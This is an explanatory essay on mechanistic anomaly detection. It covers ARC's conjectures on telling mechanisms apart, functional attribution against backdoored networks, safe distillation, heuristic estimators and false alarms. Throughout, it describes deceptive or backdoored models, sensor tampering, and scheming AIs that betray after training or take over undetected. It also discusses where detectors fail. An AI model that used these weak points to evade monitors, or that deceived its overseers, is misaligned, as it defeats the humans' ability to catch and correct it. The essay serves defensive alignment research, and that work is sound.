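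The test of functional attribution on a quirky addition model is better evidence that the method responds to how the network handles an input. The prompts for Alice and Bob had the same form, and the model answered "True" or "False" to both, but a version of the method that compared all the prompts with one another separated the two groups perfectly. However, the test examples were no harder than the training ones, and other detectors had already scored perfectly on addition. Nobody seems to have tried functional attribution on the review or population questions, where the other detectors did badly on Llama.

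The two settings also differ in how clean the defender's data must be. The vault algorithm needs an upper bound ε on the share of bad reasons, and the voting defence works only if very few inputs are contaminated. Functional attribution tolerated much more contamination in the one case Keenan and colleagues tested. They added triggered images to the trusted set for a network with a blended-picture backdoor and measured the AUROC of three versions of their score.

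| Trusted images with the same trigger | Average correlation | Highest class average | Version that also compares the size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |

Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. Averaging helps explain why the first version declines slowly. Suppose the loss on a triggered image correlates perfectly with the losses on other triggered images and not at all with those on clean ones. If 5 percent of the trusted images contain the trigger, its average correlation with them rises only from 0 to 0.05. That is still low when clean images typically average 0.3, but not when they average 0.06. The vault algorithm fails more abruptly, since it stops flagging a bad reason as soon as that reason's share exceeds ε.

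The experimental results are also averages, whereas the game is about the worst case. On one combination of dataset and attack, the version of functional attribution with the best overall average scored 0.765. The other two versions that judged images one at a time scored 0.500, the same as doing nothing, while an older defence scored 0.999. An attacker who could read the defender's code would choose an attack like this one.

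Each language-model test had only 313 normal prompts, so even if the detector raised no false alarms on them, its actual false-alarm rate could be almost 1 percent. That rate could produce thousands of false alarms a day in a widely used system.

Jenner raises a more basic concern, that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor stand-in for the cases that matter. Researchers train a backdoored model on examples of its bad behaviour, but a deceptive model might misbehave for the first time after training ends. This difference also weakens the argument about flat directions, which assumes that someone added a separate mechanism to the network while preserving its normal behaviour. A deceptive model might use the same weights to plan its misbehaviour and its ordinary answers. The losses on normal and anomalous inputs could then rise and fall together, and functional attribution would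 detect nothing unusual.

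## Prime numbers and Carmichael numbers: whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

Every detector so far depends on the assumption that when a model can reach the same output in two ways, some fast test can identify which way it used. Christiano stated this assumption as a conjecture in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (December 2022) and called it ARC's "plan A". The conjecture is that whenever two clearly distinct mechanisms can make a function output 1, an efficient test can identify which one was responsible on a given input.

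*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an easy case. A circuit receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if b is at least as large as the other two, or if a equals c. On random inputs, the first condition holds about a third of the time and the second almost never. If the circuit outputs 1 on (7, 2, 7), comparing b with a is enough to show that the usual reason doesn't apply.

Telling two mechanisms apart is harder when a function's output depends on a fact that the function never computes. Christiano's hardest example is the Fermat test, a fast way to check whether a number is prime.

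### Two reasons for passing the Fermat test

To test a number n, we pick a random smaller number a, raise it to the power n, and divide by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For n = 7 and a = 3, we get 3⁷ = 2,187 = 7 × 312 + 3, so 7 passes. For n = 6 and a = 2, we get 2⁶ = 64 = 6 × 10 + 4, so 6 fails. Repeated squaring makes the calculation fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

Primes pass for every choice of a, and most composite numbers fail within one or two tries. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

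Fermat's little theorem explains why. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 for each of the three primes, unless that prime divides a. Multiplying by a once more, we find that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder for all three primes, and therefore for 561. (If one of the primes divides a, both remainders are zero.)

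A prime n passes because its only prime factor p is n itself, so p − 1 equals n − 1. For 561, three divisibility conditions happen to hold. *Carmichael Numbers*, a set of notes from Stanford, includes a proof that a Carmichael number can't be the product of two different primes. If n = pq and p is the larger prime, then n − 1 = q(p − 1) + (q − 1), so p − 1 would have to divide the smaller positive number q − 1, which is impossible.

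### Searching for a number that passes

Carmichael numbers are so rare that they hardly matter for random inputs. In *Algorithms for Carmichael Numbers*, Shallue and Webster found 308,279,939 of them below 10²⁴, where there are about 60 trillion times as many primes. According to a textbook footnote quoted in the blog post *Mathematics and engineering*, a very large random number is less likely to fool the test than cosmic radiation is to cause a computer error.

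A search can change these odds. Suppose we want a prime with a property shared by only one in 10¹⁵ primes but half of all Carmichael numbers. Below 10²⁴, about 18 million primes and 154 million Carmichael numbers have it. An AI that looks for any number that has the property and passes the Fermat test will return a Carmichael number about nine times out of ten.

In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a forecast that the cameras will show people safe and smiling. The primes are actions that keep people safe, and the Carmichael numbers are actions that tamper with the sensors. The predictor might forecast the same footage for both without computing which kind of action it is given. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds a reason to expect a search for actions that pass the test to select tampering. If keeping people safe becomes harder, for instance because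 hostile AI systems improve, tampering actions will eventually outnumber protective ones.

### Telling 561 from a prime

Primality doesn't refute the conjecture, because better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test looks for square roots of 1 modulo n other than 1 and n − 1, which a prime n cannot have. If n is prime and x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1), so it must divide one of the two factors, and x leaves a remainder of either 1 or n − 1.

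Here are the remainders for n = 561 and base 2. Each power is the square of the one before.

| Power | Remainder after division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The Fermat test uses only the end of this calculation, where 561 looks like a prime. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and 560, which is impossible modulo a prime. This happens because 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 or 11, but a remainder of 16, which is equivalent to −1, when divided by 17. 561 passes the Fermat test for all 560 possible bases, but passes the Rabin–Miller test for only 10 of them.

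The bases should be random, because someone who always tried the same few could be fooled by a number chosen to pass for those bases. *Ours goes to 211* (Alcantarilla Sánchez, Cottaar and colleagues, 2026) shows that some Carmichael numbers pass another strong test, Solovay–Strassen, for many bases, and one of them passes for 47 prime bases. Even so, at least half of all bases would expose any given composite number in that test.

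A randomised version of the AKS test replaces the number a with the expression a + X. If n is prime, the coefficients of (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ have the same remainders when divided by n. For example, (1 + X)³ = 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and taking remainders after dividing the coefficients by 3 leaves 1 + X³. For n = 4, the expansion contains 6X², which leaves 2X², so 4 fails. A large n would produce far too many terms, so the test sets X^r = 1 for some small r, which combines them into r terms. Composite numbers still fail with high probability.

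### Learning the weak test without the strong one

The conjecture is that an efficient test exists, but people also have to find it. Training might produce a predictor that works like the Fermat test while nobody has a method for producing anything like Rabin–Miller. Mathematicians were once in this position, since they knew the Fermat test long before the reliable tests of the 1970s.

The stronger tests resemble the Fermat test, but there is no obvious way to derive them from it automatically. They are also somewhat more complex, so learning one from scratch might be much harder than learning the Fermat test was. Christiano would like a short recipe instead, such as "randomise these parts of the calculation". If the recipe takes fewer parameters to specify than the Fermat test, finding the recipe might be no harder than finding the test was.

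He thought such a recipe was plausible, particularly for AKS. Even that wouldn't settle the question, because one of the two learning problems might still be easier for gradient descent. The recipe would also have to reveal something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which he thought would be very difficult.

Every circuit with a cryptographically hidden backdoor has a trivial test, which is to compare the input with the trigger, but the defender can't find that test efficiently. The circuit theorem therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, but it rules out the most convenient way of using it, which is a single fast procedure that turns any circuit into a test for its mechanisms. To work, such a procedure would need extra information about the circuit, which people would have to be able to learn along with the model.

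### Arguments about the conjecture

The main intuition for thinking that two mechanisms can always be told apart is that it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a circuit does while remaining undetectable. In 2022, Christiano knew of no clear counterexample. Primality came closest, but its mechanisms turned out to be distinguishable. Shallue and Webster prove that, if the extended Riemann hypothesis holds, a computer can recognise Carmichael numbers directly in polynomial time.

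But the intuition is weaker than it looks. The Fermat test responds to the factors of n without computing them, and a determinant can similarly show that a solution exists without identifying it. Suppose two workers must each take one of two jobs. We make a grid with a random non-zero number wherever a worker can do a job and a zero elsewhere. The determinant is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, and each diagonal is one way of assigning the jobs. If the determinant isn't zero, a full assignment exists. If it is zero, there may be no assignment, or the two products may have cancelled, as in 2 × 6 − 3 × 4. These two causes of a zero are easy to tell apart, because a cancellation will almost certainly disappear if we draw new random numbers.

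The conjecture also covers every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks. Christiano had seen nothing like it and thought such a sweeping claim was probably false. He saw about a 20 percent chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

The lack of counterexamples is hard to interpret because nobody has defined "distinct mechanism". A reader of Christiano's post proposed a counterexample that uses polynomials whose variables can only be 0 or 1. The polynomial x² − x has non-zero coefficients but equals zero at both 0 and 1. An efficient randomised algorithm can check whether a polynomial has any non-zero coefficients. It accepts x² − x, and also polynomials that take a non-zero value when each variable is set to some choice of 0 or 1. Telling these two cases apart is intractable in general,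 under standard assumptions.

Whether this counts depends on what a mechanism is. One could argue that the algorithm outputs yes for the same reason each time, because it found a non-zero coefficient, and that the reader has added a distinction the algorithm doesn't use. But the same argument works for the Fermat test. A number n passes for every a exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. Both 7 and 561 meet this condition, so one could argue that primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test by the same mechanism. Christiano warned that people might redraw the categories in this way to avoid facing a counterexample.

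Xu told Filan that by "mechanism" he meant something close to a heuristic argument, but that term is also undefined. Looking at which parts of a network are active doesn't settle whether two mechanisms are different either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou (2026) extracted the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour in language models, using groups of inputs that differed in frequency. The subnetworks had different structures, but a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of their performance in all but the smallest models. Swapping internal representations between groups also worked. Even repeated extractions on one group gave different subnetworks, so a detector that treated each new structure as a new mechanism would raise many false alarms.

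As of December 2026, there seems to be no accepted counterexample, no proof, and no published revision of the 20 percent estimate. ARC has since precisely stated a related conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns a property that a random reversible circuit would almost never have. Under the conjecture, any circuit that does have the property has some special structure that explains why, and a string of polynomial length can express that structure. If true, the conjecture would guarantee that explanations exist, but not that anyone could use them to tell which mechanism produced a particular output.

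ARC has also changed its priorities. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new focus on predicting a network's outputs more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs, and in 2026 ARC listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is a critique by a former ARC researcher. In a 2026 reply to it, ARC says it hopes that the explanation it plans to build up during training will need only about as many parameters as the network itself. If that works, it would address the worry about finding the strong test too late.

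### What would fail along with it

If no efficient test can recognise sensor tampering specifically, other approaches to alignment face the same problem. Training a model to report honestly works by giving honest answers a low loss. But if no efficient procedure can compute the honest answer, the model can't learn to give it through gradient descent, however well people design the loss. ARC points out that even perfect labels for every training situation wouldn't help. It considers this problem deeper than eliciting latent knowledge, since there may be no knowledge in the model to elicit.

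Interpretability has the same limit. It can help when people don't know how to train a model to find an existing test, but not when no test exists. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge, and in amplification, people use AI assistants to work through hard questions. Both would struggle if the best plans came from an opaque predictor that neither the judge nor the assistants could question. Christiano saw one consolation in that these methods might then produce weaker systems instead of dangerous ones. That could still be catastrophic if other developers used the stronger, unsafe systems and nobody coordinated to stop them.

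An AI that can't tell tampering from success would still competently choose actions that disempower people, even if one could call this an honest mistake rather than an alignment failure. Christiano found the situation very strange, but he didn't want to dismiss it by appealing to a word as vague as "knowledge". He also thought that even in fairly pessimistic cases, people might be able to manage these problems for a long time, possibly with systems well beyond human ability.

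### Three fallbacks

The most direct fallback is to make tampering harder than doing the task. People could install many redundant sensors and use AI to look for ways of defeating them. They would only need to decide whether a given record of actions and observations might involve tampering, and they could reject anything suspicious, so they wouldn't need a sensor that always detects a rebellion. They could also watch for an AI that builds another agent to do the tampering.

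Christiano had two worries about this. If a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a data centre, a successful takeover could rewrite every reading afterwards. He also worried that the most capable systems would still favour tampering, and that only the balance of physical power would hold them back. One mistaken assumption could be enough to upset that balance.

A less demanding proposal is to harden the sensors so that a planner trying random actions would almost never tamper with them successfully. Any real danger would then come from a system that proposes actions aimed at tampering, and perhaps that system can recognize tampering even if the predictor can't. Carmichael numbers give some reason to think so. One way to construct them is to multiply 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 when all three are prime, which gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729 for k = 1. Anyone who uses this method knows the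 factors, and so knows that the result isn't prime. But nobody has shown that every effective method of tampering similarly lets the system using it know that it is tampering, and Christiano regarded this step as the main obstacle.

The vaguest proposal is to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, design detectors that catch any tampering the AI knows about, and then check that the AI knows enough. One could try to show that a predictor with a detailed mechanical understanding of a situation can't fail to distinguish two mechanisms the way the Fermat test does. Being prime may be an unusually simple fact, whereas a person standing in a room has many parts and effects that a good predictor would have to represent. People could also monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer honest questions about the world and treat a sudden increase as a warning.

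## A fast model checked against a slow trusted one, and what counts as an explanation

In most of the cases so far, someone has to decide what counts as a different mechanism. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has often worked on a simpler problem, called safe distillation, that avoids this decision. A trusted model, T, gives good answers but is very slow, for example because it writes out long chains of reasoning. People train a second model, U, to do the same tasks much faster. U agrees with T in training but may be scheming to behave differently afterward. The task is to build a detector that takes about as long to run as U and raises an alarm whenever U's answer differs from the one T would give.

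If both models answer yes or no, an anomaly is any input x for which U(x) ≠ T(x). This definition doesn't depend on whether U used its usual mechanism, and anyone can settle a disputed case by running T. The detector may make mistakes, as long as false alarms are rare and it is very likely to catch a betrayal.

Running T on every input would make U pointless, and spot checks don't help much. If T takes 10,000 times as long as U, checking one answer in 10,000 would double the total computing time but have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching a single deceptive answer. Training another fast model on T's answers isn't a safe solution either, because that model could also be deceptive.

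There is some reason to think a fast detector could exist. U learned to give T's answers, so the information needed to predict them should be somewhere inside U, even when U answers differently. The detector would have to find that information and ignore whatever makes U answer differently.

### Chess and exhaustive search

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that having T makes the problem much easier. He recalls only a vague plan to use T by matching parts of U with the parts of T that do the same job, then predicting T's answer from those parts of U.

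His counterexample is a chess-playing network U and a program T that uses minimax, which considers every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking just six moves ahead (three for each side) means examining 729 million lines of play. U does no such search, but if it is strong, it will often choose the same move as T. To explain this agreement, we would need to know why U's rules of thumb tend to lead to winning positions, which is a fact about chess that matching parts of the two programs wouldn't reveal.

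Matolcsi sees the same difficulty in more realistic cases. U might answer in a single pass through its network, while T reasons at length. If they can also search the web or consult people, the explanation for their agreement depends partly on the web's contents. He concludes that T helps state the question clearly but doesn't help answer it, and that people would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples.

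ARC doesn't seem to have published a way to match the parts of U and T. Its later work suggests a different approach, which Christiano described in the comments on *Returning to ARC* when a reader asked about chess programs. People would estimate how likely U is to win from a given position, instead of comparing its moves with T's. With a good explanation of U, they should be able to do this by analysing the network and the rules of chess, using less computation than playing many games. If U switched to playing badly, the estimate would fall, because the explanation has to include whatever makes U more likely to win when it plays to win.

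This replaces T with a formal definition of success, which is available for chess but not for most real tasks. Christiano also expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also changed its view of which facts need an explanation. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* suggested that some regularities, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn, might have no explanation beyond an observed average. Matolcsi objected that if ARC accepted such facts without explanation, it might also have to accept "the model behaves well when asked". Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a computation, and to learn only facts about the outside world from data. An ARC researcher's personal account gives a reason for treating the model and the world differently. Training has optimised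 the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nobody has optimised the world in this way unless someone has poisoned the data.

### Estimates that new facts can overturn

The heuristic arguments that ARC hopes to use as explanations rely mainly on the presumption of independence. If we know the chances of two events but nothing about how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the chance that both happen, then revise the estimate if we later find a connection.

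*Formalizing the presumption of independence* illustrates this with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime, so we might guess that x and x + 2 are both prime about once in 190 tries. The same reasoning gives the same answer for x and x + 1, but one of the two is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For twin primes, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections partly cancel this increase, and the final estimate is about 30 percent higher than the first guess.

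To make this precise, the 2022 paper lists six properties that a heuristic estimator, the hypothetical program that turns such arguments into a best guess, should have:

- It gives the correct value for constants.
- Its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates for the parts.
- It respects proofs, so a proof that a quantity is at least zero can stop it from returning a negative number.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
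- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change them either.
- It presumes independence when no argument suggests a connection.

Its authors knew of no estimator that had all six. One simple estimator that fails returns the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible. Let A and B be two bits about which we can prove nothing. Each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) could be 0 or 1, so the estimator returns ½ for each, and these estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products is always 1, so their actual sum is 1.

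### Keeping track of connections

A circuit with three random input bits shows how an estimator can correct the presumption of independence. ARC uses this example:

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

Each of the two brackets equals 1 on a quarter of inputs, so if we presume they are independent, the circuit should output 1 on 1/16 of inputs. The true figure is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because both brackets use x₂.

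Cumulants are numbers that record such connections. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of two variables is their covariance. The average of a product is

E[AB] = κ(A)κ(B) + κ(A, B).

The first term, 1/16, is the estimate that treats A and B as independent. The covariance κ(A, B) is the variance of the shared bit times the means of the other two bits, or ¼ × ½ × ½ = 1/16. Adding the two terms gives 1/8, and the calculation doesn't require running the circuit on any input.

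Some connections appear only among three or more variables. If you toss two fair coins and let a third variable be 1 when they match, any two of the three variables are independent. Presuming that all three are independent gives a 1/8 chance of two heads and a match, but the real chance is 1/4, because two heads always match. The third-order cumulant equals the difference of 1/8.

Cumulant propagation applies this method to a whole network. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, leaving out any above a chosen order. It has to leave most of them out because a layer of 1,000 neurons has about half a million pairs and over 160 million triples.

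People can also test an explanation by experiment. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, replaces values inside a network with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If someone claims that A and B are unrelated, we can compute A from one random input and B from another. The circuit's average output then drops from 1/8 to 1/16, so the claim is wrong. If the claim is that A and B are related only through x₂, we choose two inputs with the same x₂, and the average stays at 1/8.

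Causal scrubbing works on networks today, but it relies on sampled inputs. If a mechanism is active on only one input in a billion, scrambling it will almost never change the measured average. A deceptive model's plan for betrayal could be such a mechanism.

### From an estimate to an alarm

In their 2024 paper on heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues proposed an anomaly test that flags an input when the model does much better on it than the usual arguments predict.

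Suppose two cameras always agree on trusted inputs because both record light from the same diamond. On a new input, the predictor represents the vault as empty but forecasts a diamond on both cameras. The explanation no longer accounts for the two pictures agreeing, so the estimator treats them as independent. If each camera shows a false diamond once in 100 times, the estimated chance of both doing so is 1 in 10,000. Both do so here, so something else probably connects them, such as someone tampering with both.

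A gap between the estimate and the actual loss is evidence of a new mechanism only if the estimator isn't biased. If its estimates were always too high, it would flag everything. The 2024 paper therefore argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any proofs, each digit is estimated at 4.5, the average, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78. Before seeing a proof, the estimator should not be able to predict whether its estimate will go up or down.

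In symbols, let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This requirement resembles the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, but a program might meet it trivially, by detecting when a question is about its own future estimate and returning its current one.

Christiano and colleagues also considered requiring the errors to average zero over some distribution of similar problems. They tested this standard on a simple problem, estimating the average product of correlated normal variables. Even there, they found that combining estimates linearly to meet the standard is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The choice of distribution also seemed arbitrary. They rejected this approach and had no replacement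 that satisfied them, so the anomaly test depends on an estimator that nobody has fully defined.

### Why finding an explanation may be the hardest part

ARC's 2022 plan was to define explanations formally, find them for important behaviours, and check whether a particular output happened because of a given explanation. It expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. Finding explanations seemed to be the main technical risk.

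If explanations had a formal definition, a computer could score each candidate, and finding one would become a search. ARC hoped an explanation would need no more parameters than the model it explains. A random search for the explanation would then take no longer than a random search for the model, and the two searches could run side by side.

But explanations can be larger than the things they explain. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some regularities in the grid may arise only from a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more than 200 bits to describe. ARC answers that such a pattern has a large effect only if it often appears in random grids, so a search that examines as many random cells as the model simulates should find it.

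This argument covers one kind of example, and ARC presented the general claim as a plausible conjecture. Gradient descent, which produces real networks, is harder to analyse than a random search. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but puts the chance that explanations for neural networks are tractable to find at "less than 50-50". He is optimistic mainly because mathematicians, working by hand, have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them.

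ARC can't yet do this even for very small networks. Christiano says it would be a huge milestone to explain the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One of these models has only 432 parameters.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has tested its ideas about explanations by comparing them with random sampling. One can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and taking the mean. With 10,000 samples and an output of 0 or 1, the typical error is at most 0.005. ARC conjectures that an estimator with a good explanation of the network can always be at least as accurate in the same time, without assuming that the inputs it has checked are representative of the rest. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

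In the full version, a network with parameters θ takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The estimator receives θ, an explanation π, the context c and an error tolerance ε. For every θ, there should be an explanation, of length at most proportional to that of θ, with which the estimator meets three conditions:

1. It takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output.
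3. It is mechanistic.

Without the context, the explanation could just be the correct answer, and the estimator would copy it. An explanation can't list the answers for every context, so it has to describe how the network works.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows what it means. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a crude explanation suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Someone using random sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it uses the 100 observed outputs and keeps the original estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists, and the estimator needs that explanation before it may return 1.

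This makes sense for a network that may be deceptive, since it could behave well on every input that people check, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network. A mechanistic estimate can also be far more efficient than sampling for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows how the conditions combine can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in total.

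Under a further version of the principle, for any training procedure there is another procedure that can produce the explanation using a similar amount of compute. This would make the principle useful in practice, since we can use an explanation only if we can find it.

Even then, the principle is about averages. In safe distillation, it might tell us how often U disagrees with T, but not whether U disagrees on the input in front of us. ARC's 2025 plan therefore kept a separate role for anomaly detection. Let C(x) be 1 if a catastrophe detector objects to the model's output on x, and let A(x) be 1 if C(x) is 0 for an unusual reason. People would train the model to minimise the average of

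max{C(x), A(x)}.

The model would then receive the same penalty for fooling the catastrophe detector as for causing a catastrophe that the detector detects, but someone would have to build A first.

### Random networks

ARC's main published result on the principle concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of one of these networks with random weights. The estimate is calculated from that particular network's weights, without running the network.

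They proved that for a network with n neurons per layer, the method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider. With K = 3, doubling the width of a large network cuts the squared error to about an eighth.

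In experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small.

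The method's advantage over sampling was clearest for rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, while sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

These random networks haven't learned anything, so they need no explanation beyond their weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the step from random to trained networks to be much harder. Training can create strong connections among many neurons at once, and a method that drops high-order cumulants would miss them. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees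 stop applying once the weights are no longer random.

### Anomaly detection on the back burner

In June 2026, the ARC researcher wrote in a personal account that the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection made sense in English, but that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". The researcher couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many colleagues remained optimistic, but the subject was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC worked on why models get a low loss at all.

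Christiano's return as executive director later that year didn't change this order. In *Returning to ARC*, he still expects mechanistic explanations to help people train models on the causes of what they observe, rather than on the observations alone. But ARC has spent little time on this recently because he thinks finding explanations will probably be the bottleneck. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

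The Alignment Research Center has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. As of December 2026, it doesn't seem to have published a formal conjecture about anomaly detection. Other groups are moving away from complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully understand networks to work that can help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words.

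Good probability estimates could help people detect some anomalies without defining what an anomaly is. In the comments on his post, Christiano suggests asking an estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated a particular incident. The estimated probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, but it wouldn't if the model could do so in a way that even an investigation would miss. People could ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most revealing moment. Christiano thinks that answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but that people will eventually still need a way to refer to the causes of their observations. Nobody has managed to state that part of the original problem formally.

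## Good outcomes reached in new ways: the false-alarm problem

The diamond in the vault can appear safe for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops a thief, or someone tampers with the sensors. People want the AI to use clever defences and never tamper with the sensors. But if all the trusted examples come from days when no robber came, defence and tampering are both unusual reasons for the diamond to appear safe, so a detector that flags unusual reasons may flag both.

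The Alignment Research Center raised this problem in an appendix to its 2022 post. It believed that the vault algorithm could probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence, but feared that it might also distinguish a clever defence from a day with no attempted theft. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the predictor allows for thieves even on days when none come. Of the cases where the diamond appears safe, 99.8 percent involve no attempted theft, 0.1 percent involve a clever defence, and 0.1 percent involve tampering. The algorithm flags a reason for the diamond appearing safe if that reason accounts for at most a fraction ε of these cases. It therefore flags both defence and tampering if ε is 0.001 or more, and neither if ε is smaller.

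ARC considered these false alarms much more severe than those on familiar inputs. Good outcomes on familiar inputs seldom happen for unusual reasons, but once robbers start coming, nearly every good plan depends on a defence.

Vaniver commented on the Alignment Research Center's post that good outcomes are typically reached in new ways. If people ask an AI to cure a cancer that nobody can cure yet, they have no examples of a cure working, so the new drug can't work for the usual reason. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but can stay healthy for a new one.

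That distinction is hard to build into a detector. Filan imagined an AI that has always protected the diamond by building walls. Then the devil appears, and the AI has to win a game of chess to keep the diamond safe. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism. Ignoring how the AI came up with its plan doesn't help, because the chess game is part of how the plan keeps the diamond safe.

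### How common the alarms would be

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, gives a more extreme example. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which were not used in any of the trusted examples, to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this battle and exclude tampering.

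Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that a detector based only on examples would flag some harmless events, but most expected it to do so only when something outlandish happened. Matolcsi feared constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

Xu was optimistic on the grounds that models handle most new events with general methods they already have. An AI journalist that has never seen a coup can still report one by describing what its cameras show. Filan replied with the example of an AI that commands the army during the coup and has to think about problems it has never faced. One could say that this AI reasons as usual, but that description is so broad that it might also cover a scheming AI that finally acts on a motive it has always had.

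### Sending flagged cases to people

The Alignment Research Center gave several reasons for continuing anyway. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, and might find solutions that nobody understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera in the usual way. An AI guarding the vault has to cope with new situations, but a detector for deceptive alignment might only need to flag them for people to examine. Most importantly, ARC saw plausible ways to fix the problem.

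Xu described to Filan how checking flagged cases might work. People list every mechanism that was active in training and flag any case that involves another one. They inspect each flagged case and, if it is harmless, add its mechanism to the list. This suits a world that changes slowly, where people have time to decide and the AI doesn't need to do things they can't understand.

Xu expected few false alarms as long as new inputs resemble the old ones, because a mechanism that never appeared in a million trusted examples must be rare. But many mechanisms that are individually rare can together account for a noticeable share of inputs. If 10,000 of the million examples each used a mechanism that no other example used, a standard statistical estimate is that about 1 percent of new inputs will use a mechanism that never appeared in the trusted examples.

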